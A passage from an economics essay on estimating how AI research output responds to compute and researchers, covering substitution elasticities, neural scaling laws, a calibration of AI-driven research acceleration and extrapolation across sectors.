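| DeepMind only | 2.30 | 0.7 to 3.9 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | 0.7 to 1.1 | −0.13 |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 | 2.2 to 3.4 | 0.13 |

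They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but 0.89 is below 1 while the main estimate is above it, and three of the six intervals include 1. So the finding that compute and researchers are substitutes depends on how one calculates the price of compute. The instrument is meant to deal with productivity gains that raise both researchers' pay and their use of computers. It probably does little about the larger problem that local wages, compute prices and the size of models each moved steadily in one direction for a decade.

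Whitfill and Wu are cautious about both versions because the data are unreliable, there are few companies, all researchers are assumed to be alike, and growth in training compute explains much of the variation. They offer one argument for the version with experiments, which is that adding training compute as a control should not have changed the estimate if the simpler version were right. That test would be reasonable with independent data on research compute, but the control is three times the figure for research compute, so adding it was bound to change the estimate.

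Engineering provides a better argument for counting experiments. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, most of the measured efficiency gains in language models came from innovations that save proportionally more compute in larger runs, and small tests could easily miss such gains. If that is typical, a laboratory that doubles both its research compute and its largest training run can run no more useful experiments than before. The compute elasticity would then depend on whether the largest training runs are also growing. But researchers may get better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones, which would raise x. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, still consider it unclear whether experiments need more compute as training runs grow.

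### Substitution or changing usefulness

Better records of research compute would repair the second regression, but they would not settle the choice between the two versions. Let B_C be the usefulness of one operation and B_L the usefulness of one researcher, and allow both to change over time. The estimating equation becomes

log(C/L) = σ · log(p_L/p_C) + (σ − 1) · log(B_C/B_L) + constant

Economists call a change in B_C/B_L biased technical change. They can observe prices and quantities but not usefulness. Suppose pay rises 30% a year relative to the price of an operation and compute per researcher rises 36% a year, with all growth rates in logarithms. Many values of σ fit these figures perfectly, each with a different path for usefulness.

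| σ | Yearly change in B_C/B_L needed to fit | Yearly growth in compute per researcher if relative prices stop changing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −60% | 12% |
| 1.2 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | −24% | −24% |

Data on output are not enough to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers. They add one equation for each year, but each year has two unknowns, the productivity of compute and the productivity of researchers, so almost any σ can still fit the data. This is the Diamond–McFadden impossibility theorem, and it applies to every attempt to estimate σ from a single history of prices and quantities.

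The two versions for AI laboratories make different assumptions about B_C. Counting operations assumes that an operation was as useful in 2024 as in 2014, relative to a researcher. If we count experiments instead, we assume that an operation's usefulness falls in exact proportion as the largest training run grows, and the truth could easily lie between the two. The last column shows that the explanations make different predictions once prices depart from their trend, so a sharp change in chip prices would help distinguish them if usefulness kept changing at its old rate.

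### Research capital in the United States

The same theorem applies to estimates of σ for research outside AI. In *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) studied the whole American economy from 1968 to 2019, using patent applications to measure research output. Over that period patent applications grew by 3.2% a year, research capital by 3.4% and research labour by 2.1%. They fitted the CES function and the cost-minimising condition together and estimated σ at 0.7 to 0.8, clearly below 1.

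They could estimate σ only by restricting how usefulness could change. The table shows the estimates from the same data under four sets of restrictions.

| Assumed usefulness of researchers | Assumed usefulness of capital | σ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows at a steady rate | Grows at a steady rate | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| Growth may speed up or slow down | Constant | 2.53 | 0.92 |
| Growth may speed up or slow down | Growth may speed up or slow down | 0.99 | 0.17 |
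| Grows at a steady rate | Follows a trend with a long wave | 0.79 | 0.02 |

Growiec and colleagues prefer the last row because it fits far better than the others. Patent applications grew slowly until the early 1980s, quickly until the 2000s and then slowly again, and a wave in the usefulness of capital can match those swings. They sensibly connect the wave to the spread of information technology, but a wave in the usefulness of researchers might have fitted too. The standard error of 0.02 depends on the assumed shape of the wave. It leaves out the uncertainty over which restriction is right, and the choice of restriction moved the estimate of σ from 0.74 to 2.53.

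Other measures of output gave similar results. The preferred versions gave a σ of about 0.6 with productivity growth and 0.75 to 0.84 with highly cited patents, though the highest estimate was not significantly below 1. All of these versions assume the same kind of wave, so comparing them tests the choice of output measure but not that assumption.

The measure of research capital used by Growiec and colleagues is also closer to a stock of past research than to a stock of equipment. They mention computing facilities, telescopes and particle colliders, but they built their series from investment in research and development in the national accounts. That investment is what organisations spend on doing research, and researchers' pay is a large part of it, so some of the series belongs in A, not C. They calculated the price of this capital as the real interest rate plus 15% depreciation, so it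 hardly reflects the steep fall in the cost of a computing operation.

We may still learn something about research in general from their result. They conclude that researchers lack enough of the capital needed to find ideas, and not simply that ideas are getting harder to find. If compute resembled this capital, its elasticity would fall wherever computers multiplied faster than people. We don't know whether it does, because compute, unlike a telescope, can be used to write code or choose the next experiment.

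### The test in the vision data

Comparing projects from the same year avoids part of the problem, because they all had access to the same technology. Besiroglu and colleagues used their computer vision data to check whether σ = 1 was a reasonable assumption. A full CES function is awkward to estimate, so they used an approximation that adds one term to the ordinary regression:

½ · ρ · a · b · (log L − log C)²

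If σ is 1, ρ is zero and the extra term disappears. Otherwise, it bends the relationship between compute and output. Re-estimating σ on 10,000 random resamples of the data for each model gave values that clustered tightly around 1, and were slightly above 1 for the tasks with the most data.

Their formula holds only under constant returns to scale. When a + b is less than 1, the correct term is the term above divided by a + b. The pooled estimates give a + b of about 0.45, so a ρ that they calculated as 0.20 should be 0.09, and σ should be 1.10 instead of 1.25. The correction moves every estimate of σ closer to 1, which favours their conclusion.

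The test is also less convincing because its approximation is accurate only when σ is near 1 or the projects have similar ratios of compute to talent. If σ is 0.5 and compute initially accounts for 40% of a laboratory's research effort, a hundredfold increase in compute raises effort by 66% in the exact function but cuts it by half in the approximation. Vision models differ widely in compute, so a regression using the approximation could give an estimate near 1 even if the true σ is much lower, because the approximate curve for that lower σ fits the data badly.

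The gap between log L and log C also depends on units. Counting compute in trillions of operations instead of single operations changes the gap, which changes the implied σ unless the curvature is exactly zero. The choice of scale for the index of researchers' track records has the same effect. The test also compares final training compute with the quality of a paper's authors. It can suggest that a strong team gets good results from a modest training run, but a company choosing between a thousand chips and ten engineers faces a different trade-off.

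If σ were below 1, compute's future share of the budget would be lower than the shares Besiroglu and colleagues derived from their elasticities. In their growth model, compute grows about twice as fast as the number of scientists in the long run, so compute's share would keep shrinking.

### When AI takes over tasks

The CES function has another limitation that no estimate of σ can fix. It keeps ω constant, although the work that computers can do has changed a great deal. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, starts from research tasks instead. AI can do a fraction α of them, people can do all of them, and the tasks are complements, so neglecting any of them holds back the whole. Compute in this model means inference compute, which runs AI researchers. With X for the work of these AI researchers, in units of one human researcher, research effort is

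R = [α^(1/σ) · X^ρ + (1 − α)^(1/σ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

as long as α is below X/(L + X). Beyond that point people help with the automated tasks as well, and R is simply L + X.

This looks like the ordinary function, but the weights depend on what AI can do. Take σ = 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, and a laboratory whose AI systems do as much work as ten times its human staff. If AI can do half of the tasks, 1% more compute raises research effort by 0.19%. With the same compute and staff, the increase is 0.69% if AI can do 80% of the tasks. An economist who assumed a constant ω would see compute becoming more important as it grew, and might conclude that σ was above 1.

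Tadepalli took the value of 0.61 from Epoch AI's model of automation rather than estimating it, and allowed for anything from 0 to 0.83. Models of this kind base their values on how easily capital replaces labour in the wider economy. The model also leaves out experimental compute, which Tadepalli names as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. Its σ therefore describes how far abundant work on some tasks makes up for scarce work on others, whereas Whitfill and Wu asked how far careful thought makes up for a shortage of experiments.

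The distinction between inference compute and experimental compute matters for the compute elasticity because inference compute can replace researchers directly, even if experimental compute and researchers are strong complements. In Whitfill and Wu's model, AI researchers add to research labor (L), and only the compute for experiments counts as C. A laboratory that shifts chips from experiments to coding agents therefore lowers C and raises L, while its total compute stays the same.

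Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a function. They argue that nobody understands well enough how AI and human researchers differ, and that it may be possible to measure the elasticity at the current mix without that understanding. This is a reasonable way to estimate the effect of a few per cent more compute, but it doesn't help with a tenfold increase, for which the three values of σ in the first table imply from 2.1 to 3.7 times the research effort.

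### What an experiment would have to vary

Randomly assigning compute and staff would avoid both the theorem and the missing records, but a small change in inputs would reveal little about σ. In the first table, doubling compute raises research effort by 29% at σ = 0.75 and by 37% at σ = 2.5. Research output varies so much that an experiment with any plausible number of teams could not reliably distinguish the two. The survey of managers that Cunningham and colleagues propose has the same weakness because it asks only about doublings, and few managers could say whether doubling their chips would bring 29% or 37% more progress.

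Larger changes in compute separate the values of σ much better. With a hundred times the compute and the same staff, research effort rises threefold at σ = 0.75 and 25-fold at σ = 2.5. A company could not give many human teams a hundredfold increase, but it could do so with AI agents by varying the number of agents and the compute for their experiments independently. It would also have to vary the size of the experiments. If the agents learned as much from a hundred small runs as from one large run with the same total compute, the right measure of compute would be the number of operations. Otherwise, it would be the number of near-frontier experiments.

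## What neural scaling laws can and cannot supply

AI researchers train the same model design many times, varying the compute over a very wide range, and measure how well each version predicts text it has not seen. A neural scaling law is the curve that fits the results. Like the knowledge production function, it has an exponent on compute, and researchers can usually estimate that exponent far more precisely than anyone can estimate an elasticity from sector data. But the law describes how good a model becomes when only the training run gets bigger, which requires no new discoveries.

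### How researchers fit a scaling law

The standard formula is

error = E₀ + B · T^(−k)

where T is training compute and B is a constant. For language models, the error is usually the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next word. E₀ is a floor that no amount of compute would remove, since nobody can predict every next word. Everything above the floor is reducible error, and k is the percentage by which it falls when compute rises by 1%. Douglas and Verstyuk report exponents between 0.05 and 0.15 for a wide selection of models, although one study of reinforcement learning found 0.6.

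| k | Fall in reducible error from ten times the compute | Compute needed to halve reducible error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11% | 1,000,000 times as much |
| 0.10 | 21% | 1,000 times as much |
| 0.15 | 29% | 100 times as much |

A fuller version separates the two things that extra compute pays for, a larger model and more training data:

error = E₀ + G/P^γ + H/D^β

Here P is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), D is the amount of data, and G and H are constants. Training compute is roughly proportional to P · D. If γ and β are equal, extra compute is best used to increase parameters and data by the same factor, and k is half of β. With β = 0.3, for example, a hundredfold increase in compute allows ten times the parameters and ten times the data, which halves the reducible error.

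The exponent k also depends on the floor, which researchers have to estimate. Suppose the loss falls from 2.90 to 2.79 with ten times the compute. If the floor is 1.9, reducible error has fallen by 11% and k is about 0.05. If the floor is 1.5, the same two losses give a k of about 0.035.

In the artificial panel, managers gave more compute to promising projects, which raised the estimated elasticity from 0.15 to 0.35. That can't happen in a scaling experiment, because the experimenter sets the size of each run before seeing its result. The team, code and data also stay the same throughout, so there is no need for an instrument. The main limit is that large runs are expensive, so experimenters fit the curve to small runs and extrapolate.

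### From the 2020 law to current evidence

Extrapolating from scaling laws has gone wrong before. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues fitted a law implying that extra compute should go mainly to larger models, with data growing more slowly. The 2022 Chinchilla law replaced it and implied that both should grow equally. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, later work traced the 2020 error to small models, to leaving some parameters out of the count, and to a fixed warm-up period at the start of training. The two approaches lead to similar efficiency at the sizes Kaplan's team tested, but diverge at larger ones. Experimenters can therefore prevent reverse causation by controlling compute, but that doesn't guarantee that the fitted curve holds at larger scales.

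Both laws cover pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Companies now follow this with reinforcement learning to teach the model to solve problems and write code, so the laws no longer describe a finished model. Cunningham and colleagues still treat Chinchilla as the basic published model of pretraining, and note that scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished.

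More recent experiments vary the data and the model design as well as the compute. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published model recipe and one public data collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained combinations of them with up to 10^19 operations. At that scale, better data had cut the compute needed for a given performance 12-fold, and better models 3.7-fold. An ordinary scaling experiment holds the data fixed, so its exponent does not reflect what researchers learned from improving the data.

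The size of the data effect is uncertain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that estimates for data selection in the literature are threefold or less, and excludes them from its totals as too unreliable. Patel and Han scored their models on fairly easy benchmark questions, because loss is not comparable between models trained on different data. Selecting informative data might improve answers to such questions more than it improves prediction of ordinary text.

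### From compute to capability to research

Training compute can raise research output when researchers use the resulting model. More compute makes the model more capable, and a more capable model helps them get more done. The overall effect is a product:

response of research effort to training compute = response of capability to training compute × response of research effort to capability

A scaling law can show at most how capability responds to compute, and most published laws don't show even that, because they predict loss. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models that had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

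The same is true of models whose weights anyone can download. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. At a fixed pretraining loss, their capability still rose 52% as fast as that of the best open models (95% interval 35% to 75%). The result changed little whether Ivanov measured the loss on code, web text or other material. Someone who used loss to predict capability would therefore have missed about half the improvement.

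### A calibration for AI research

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate both responses for AI research. They measure capability as e raised to the power of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Their elasticity of capability with respect to training compute is about 6.5 and comes from a regression across released models, so ten times the compute adds about 15 points to the index, and twice the compute adds 4.5.

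To estimate how research effort responds to capability, they used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. The company's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI helped engineers. If the whole fourfold gain came from those 16 points, each point added about 9%. The product is then 6.5 · 0.09 ≈ 0.59, so 1% more training compute would raise research effort by 0.59%.

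They compare the 9% with a threshold of 15%, above which AI progress would keep accelerating even without growth in compute or staff. They assume that better algorithms raise capability exactly as extra compute does, and that 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms 1% more efficient. A 1% improvement in algorithms then leads to a further gain of 0.59%, then 0.35%, and so on, and these further gains add up to about 1.4%. The gains would stop shrinking if each index point added 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort.

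The threshold falls as the long-run return to research rises. It would be 19% at a return of 0.83, the estimate for the chess program Stockfish, and 11% at 1.44, the median for computer vision. The comparison is even more sensitive to the productivity survey. The table uses logarithms throughout, so the fourfold gain gives a product of 0.56 instead of the rounded 0.59.

| Productivity gain over the 16 points | Gain per point | Product |
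|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2.1% | 0.14 |
| 2-fold | 4.3% | 0.28 |
| 4-fold | 8.7% | 0.56 |
| 11.7-fold | 15.4% | 1.00 |

The 1.4-fold and twofold gains are the ends of the range that technical workers reported in another survey. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. That figure also refers to engineers' own work, and staff are only one input to research. If people account for 41% of research spending, as in Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic, making them four times as productive raises research effort only 1.8-fold under the standard production function. The product then falls from 0.56 to 0.23.

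On the other hand, the 9% is an average over a period in which the gain per point was probably rising. If the first eight points added nothing and the last eight brought the whole fourfold gain, the current figure would be 17% per point, which is above the threshold. One survey at the end of the period can't distinguish this pattern from steady progress.

A separate calculation helps check whether 9% is plausible. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates implying that one index point is worth as much as 15% to 30% more inference compute for running AI researchers. Multiplying this by inference's share of research spending gives the effect on total research effort. A response of 8.7% per point would require a share between 29% and 58%, and reaching the threshold would require at least 51%. Nobody outside the companies knows the share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still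 low compared with the shares for staff and experiments, so the true response may well be below 9%.

The 6.5 is uncertain too, because it doesn't come from a controlled experiment. Newer models usually have more training compute, better algorithms and more reinforcement learning, and a simple regression on compute can attribute the effects of all three to compute. Since training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, an elasticity of 6.5 implies that compute alone added 9 to 10.5 points a year. But Epoch AI found that the best non-reasoning models gained only 6 points a year, while the best reasoning models have gained 14 since September 2024. Epoch AI also notes that reinforcement learning and inference compute both grew in the months when progress sped up, so their effects are hard to separate.

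Even a correct product would differ from the compute elasticity *a*, because it measures only how training compute affects the research effort of people who use the finished model, with the compute for their own experiments unchanged. It also leaves out the step from research effort to new knowledge. If 1% more effort adds 0.45% to new knowledge per period, as the pooled vision data suggest, a product of 0.56 means that 1% more training compute adds 0.25%. The benefit of running more experiments would be added to that.

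### Why the product survives a change of units

The figures of 6.5 and 9% depend on how one converts the index into a quantity of capability. Cunningham and colleagues use e raised to the power of the index, but this choice has no basis in any law of nature. Dividing the index by 10 before exponentiating would make capability respond a tenth as much to compute. A 1% rise in capability would then correspond to ten times as many index points, and so to a gain in research effort ten times as large.

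| Definition of capability | Response of capability to compute | Response of research effort to capability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| e^index | 6.5 | 0.087 | 0.56 |
| e^(index/10) | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| e^(index/32.5) | 0.20 | 2.8 | 0.56 |
| e^(index/65) | 0.10 | 5.6 | 0.56 |

This is the chain rule of calculus. With T for training compute, Q for capability and R for research effort,

d log R / d log T = (d log Q / d log T) · (d log R / d log Q)

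and the change in log Q cancels. Compute and research effort have the same meaning in every row, so the product does too. It is wrong to take 6.5 from one scale and combine it with a productivity gain per unit on another.

The cancellation also requires both responses to involve the same kind of improvement. If reinforcement learning made models better at writing code, while extra pretraining mainly gave them more general knowledge, an index point from one could help researchers more than a point from the other. Most of the 16 points behind the 9% may have come from reinforcement learning. Multiplying the 9% by a response to pretraining compute would then mix two kinds of capability, and changing the units would not correct the error.

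### Comparing 0.2 with 0.1

Douglas and Verstyuk compare their elasticity of 0.20, estimated from spending shares in American research services, with a typical scaling exponent of 0.1 ± 0.05. They call the similarity remarkable and take it as further evidence for their model. They also caution that it isn't clear the two numbers should be equal, that their industry data cover far more than AI, and that 0.20 may be an upper bound.

 

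The two exponents describe different outputs and different inputs. The compute elasticity of 0.20 relates a year's new knowledge to all the computing power in a sector, with researchers as a second input. The scaling-law exponent of 0.1 relates one model's error to the number of operations in one training run. Oil exploration has a compute elasticity but no neural scaling law. A laboratory whose researchers learned nothing from extra compute would still get lower errors from bigger training runs.

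The scaling exponent also depends on how performance is measured. If performance is the inverse of the reducible error, a k of 0.1 gives an elasticity of 0.1. If it is the inverse of the squared error, the elasticity is 0.2, which matches the 0.20 estimate exactly. On the capability scale of Cunningham and colleagues, the elasticity is 6.5. The 0.20 estimate also depends partly on a convention, the assumption of constant returns to scale.

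### Better algorithms that need bigger runs

The advantage of a better algorithm can grow with scale, but a scaling law holds the algorithm fixed, so forecasters often assume that a better algorithm acts like a fixed multiple of extra compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested this assumption by comparing transformers with the older LSTM design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a loss of 3.4 and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. At the scale of 2017's training runs, the extrapolated gap was about 77-fold.

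The gap widens because the designs have different exponents. Suppose k is 0.08 for the old design and 0.10 for the new one. The compute saving then grows in proportion to T^0.25, so it is 1.8 times as large in a run ten times as big. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the measured saving rises by 42% a year even without further discoveries.

Most of the smaller improvements since 2017 did not change the exponent, and most saved less than half of the compute. Together, the improvements tested made a small model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, less than the 21.7 times that multiplying their separate effects would give. The larger experiments used models with only 1.6 to 29 million parameters, so the gains at the scale of leading models are extrapolations.

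This matters for the calibration because Cunningham and colleagues use the response to compute as a stand-in for the response to better algorithms. In an appendix, they give an extreme example where the two differ, with A for the quality of algorithms:

capability = min(A, T) · T

Suppose the level of algorithms, A, is 100 and the size of the training run, T, is 10, giving a capability of 100. Raising A to 1,000 adds nothing, because the training run is too small to use the better algorithms. Doubling T raises capability fourfold. A scaling experiment would find that capability has an elasticity of 2 with respect to T, even though its true response to algorithms was zero.

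Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason the future may differ. Laboratories may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected large runs. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small ones.

### The 2026 break in OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed loss as a common measure for comparing developers and setting safety standards. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a later analysis by the evaluation organisation METR, covers 13 models whose loss OpenAI had measured on a fixed sample of its own code. It found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026,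 7.1 times as fast.

Under a scaling law, steady growth in compute reduces loss by less each year. If the measurements are comparable, the acceleration therefore suggests that compute, algorithmic efficiency or both began to grow faster. But the record plots loss against dates, and converting loss into compute requires an exponent and a loss floor. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that produced major results in mathematics. With an exponent of 0.1, that improvement is equivalent to 6 times the compute if the floor is zero, and to 95 times if the floor is 0.5.

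The cause of the break is also in dispute. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute at once. If so, a regression on each year's inputs would credit the compute of 2026 with discoveries from 2024 and 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI changed how it divides text into units when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, which may have distorted the measurements. He doubts that the shape of the curve is an artefact, but notes that the test sample was small.

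Capability did not follow the same path as loss. Mowshowitz points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. In 2026, loss broke its trend while two capability indices stayed on theirs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as written reasoning. Kaplan published a similar record for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and warned that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. A conversion from loss to capability fitted before 2026 would probably have failed that year.

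### Compute, workers and research agents

Estimating how research responds to capability requires evidence about people or AI agents at work. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) used scaling experiments in computer vision to estimate how accuracy improves with data, training steps and model size, then converted accuracy into working time saved. The conversion assumes that people need less time when a model leaves them with less uncertainty to resolve. The researchers applied it to 420 visual tasks, using a survey of 3,778 experts to find how much accuracy each task requires.

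One study found that companies acting alone could profitably automate work accounting for about 11% of the pay for the tasks it examined, mostly by automating part of a task. Moving from good to near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more, because the scaling law has diminishing returns. The study links compute all the way to labour, but the final step comes from a model of uncertainty rather than a measurement of workers. The tasks are also ordinary work, where the required accuracy is known, whereas in research one correct idea can be worth more than many small savings of time.

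Cunningham and colleagues describe a test of AI agents on NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. Human contributors' labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. An agent found its first improvements much more cheaply, but its progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of inference and experiments. The agent's curve comes from a single run and combines two effects, since each improvement found left fewer to find later. The flattening is therefore more informative about the long-run response than about *a*.

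The theoretical model in *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) separates the two effects. It describes an AI system that generates candidate discoveries, checks them and learns from those that pass. Some discoveries are much easier to find than others. Under the model's assumptions, the total compute needed to find D different discoveries grows in proportion to D^α, with α above 1. If α is 2, ten times the compute eventually yields about 3.2 times the discoveries.

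In the notation of the knowledge production function, this is a = 1 and φ = 1 − α. Doubling the number of candidates doubles the number of discoveries at first, but each discovery makes further ones rarer. The long-run elasticity is 1/α, or 0.5 in the example. The model has no human researchers and assumes that the system keeps exploring widely. Checking also has to improve over time, because once genuine discoveries become rare, even a small rate of false positives can add errors faster than knowledge.

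An experiment could measure the product without a capability scale. A company could train several versions of one model with different amounts of compute, randomly assign them to researchers, and compare how much the researchers achieve. If ten times the training compute made researchers 15% more productive, the elasticity would be 0.06. The calibrated product of 0.56 implies a 3.6-fold gain from the same increase in compute, so even a fairly small trial could distinguish between these effects.

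### Using a scaling law in an estimate

A scaling exponent can serve as a prior for *a*, but only a weak one. Suppose an experiment gives an elasticity of 0.40 with a standard error of 0.13. Combining it with a prior centred on 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.10 gives an estimate of 0.21. Treating the range from 0.05 to 0.15 as a 95% interval for *a* would reduce the prior's standard deviation to 0.025 and the combined estimate to 0.11. The experiment would then barely affect the estimate, even though the range describes differences between models' error curves, not uncertainty about research.

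A scaling law is more reliable when used only for the first step from computing power to research output, which is the effect of compute on a model's error. A weather agency that forecasts with neural networks could use one to predict how much a larger training run would reduce forecast errors. The agency would still need separate evidence on what its scientists could learn from the better forecasts.

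A scaling law can also provide a lower bound on how much performance improves with compute, because a laboratory can always run its existing method on a bigger machine. This helps interpret the vision estimate, which did not hold hardware fixed. Take a baseline model with 75% accuracy, a k of 0.1 and a floor of zero. With ten times the compute, the same design would reach 80%, and with a hundred times, 84%. Two teams that scaled up the baseline in this way, without discovering anything new, would produce an apparent elasticity of 0.29 in Besiroglu and colleagues' formula, well above their pooled estimates of 0.145 and 0.176.

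Longer training alone could therefore account for their whole result. Whether it does depends on how much compute the baselines used, since runs with 100 and 1,000 times the baseline's compute would give 0.17. With records of the baselines' compute, an economist could subtract the gain that the scaling law predicts for each model and run the regression on the rest.

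## Applying an estimate to other sectors, more compute and the whole economy

Besiroglu and colleagues used their estimate of about 0.15, which came from teams that trained vision models, to forecast the growth of the whole American economy. This extrapolates far beyond their data, because most research isn't computer vision, future laboratories will have far more compute and use it differently, and economic growth depends on investment and population as well as research.

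### What two sectors must have in common

An elasticity estimated in one sector applies to another only if compute contributes to research in the same way in both. Besiroglu and colleagues argue that this is increasingly the case. The transformer architecture works for images, computer code, chemistry and biology, and scaling laws have a similar shape across images, language and mathematics. This is good evidence about how models improve with compute, but weaker evidence about how much a chemist's progress depends on better models.

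Many scientists also use compute differently from the vision teams. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied 1,819 academics who use ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Those messages use inference compute, while the vision estimate covers only training runs.

Applying the estimate to other sectors also requires that they have similar access to data. The vision teams had 1.28 million labelled training images in ImageNet alone, whereas a new protein structure can take months of laboratory work. Besiroglu and colleagues accept that scarce data could lower the return to compute, but they expect their estimate to hold. One reason they give is that the scaling law for language models has separate terms for model size and data, which they take to mean that a larger model can make up for missing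 data.

The same law limits how far more compute can reduce error when data is fixed. Suppose half of a model's reducible error comes from its size and half from its data, and both exponents are 0.3. With the data fixed, ten times the compute cuts the reducible error by 25%, a thousand times cuts it by 44%, and the cut can never exceed 50%. A laboratory that could also collect more data as it grew would get cuts of 29% and 65% for the same increases in compute. Besiroglu and colleagues also expect people to pay for data wherever the research is valuable enough. That is plausible, but the comparison should then include the cost of the data, and less of the improvement would be due to compute alone.

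The mix of compute and researchers should also be similar, because the elasticity depends on that mix unless the two substitute for each other exactly as easily as the standard equation assumes.

### When testing can't keep up

Even if compute speeds up the same tasks in two sectors, the work that follows can differ. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google and MIT researchers, surveyed scientists in the US and UK about their use of AI. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week and putting most of that time back into research. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 44% of the 637 respondents said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

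A later stage of research can limit the gain from more compute in two ways. Suppose a project takes ten months, three for computing and seven for laboratory experiments, and the same people do both. If 1% more compute speeds up the computing stage by 0.5%, it speeds up the whole project by only 0.15%. Unlimited compute would still leave seven months of experiments, so output could rise by at most 43%. If a separate team runs the experiments and is already at full capacity, extra compute produces more hypotheses than the team can test, so discoveries don't increase unless the compute also helps the team choose better hypotheses.

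We can't tell from a growing backlog which case applies. If a laboratory goes from ten new hypotheses a month to twenty and from eight tests to twelve, its backlog grows faster even though it tests 50% more. The survey also relied on online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and it did not examine the quality of the hypotheses, as Codreanu told Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*.

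Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) provides firmer evidence from a randomised trial that gave 400 social scientists two months of free access to a coding agent. Half a year later, they had started 14% more empirical projects than the researchers without free access, but had not submitted or posted more papers. Six months is a short time to produce a paper, so the extra projects may yet lead to some. Until they do, an elasticity based on projects started would be a poor guide to published research.

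Fields in which a computer can also do the testing should gain the most. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) includes scenarios for different fields. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), research output in statistics and computer science would be about twice its current level with today's AI, and up to 15 or 16 times that level if AI took over every stage that isn't physical. The gains in biology and chemistry are smaller because of laboratory work. These results come from an economic model with assumed levels of automation and are not forecasts, but they are a reason to expect an elasticity estimated from AI research to fit statistics better than biology.

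### From sector figures to one for the economy

A figure for the whole economy should be an average of sector elasticities, weighted by how much each sector's research contributes to growth. With gᵢ for sector i's contribution to productivity growth and g for the total, the effect of 1% more compute in every sector is

economy-wide a = sum of (gᵢ/g) · aᵢ

The numbers in this example are invented.

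| Research | Contribution to growth, percentage points a year | Elasticity | Share of research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and AI | 0.2 | 0.40 | 61% |
| Drugs and chemicals | 0.3 | 0.10 | 23% |
| Everything else | 0.7 | 0.03 | 16% |

The economy-wide elasticity is 0.11. Weighting sectors by compute instead would give 0.27, because the sectors that use the most compute are also those where research output responds most to it. Published estimates come mainly from these sectors, so a simple average of them would probably also overstate the economy-wide figure.

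The average also changes as compute grows. With ten times the compute everywhere, software and AI would contribute 0.5 points instead of 0.2, and the economy-wide elasticity would rise to 0.16 even though no sector's own elasticity had changed. But if software became so cheap that people spent a smaller share of their income on it, further improvements in software would add less to overall growth. The sum also leaves out benefits that flow from one sector to another, which an economist would have to estimate separately and add.

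### AI systems as research labour

Extrapolating to more compute would be risky even if laboratories used it as they always have. Compute varied more than ten-thousandfold across the vision models, so a tenfold increase for a typical project stays within the range of the data. But if leading training runs have kept growing four- to fivefold a year, they are now 1,000 to 3,000 times as large as they were in 2021, when the data ended.

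The new uses of compute are a bigger problem. In the older data, compute is equipment for human researchers, but AI systems now do research tasks themselves, so compute also acts as labour. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

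In July, the company reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had risen 100-fold in six months, which means the share doubled about every four weeks. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson found a similar pace for the researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay.

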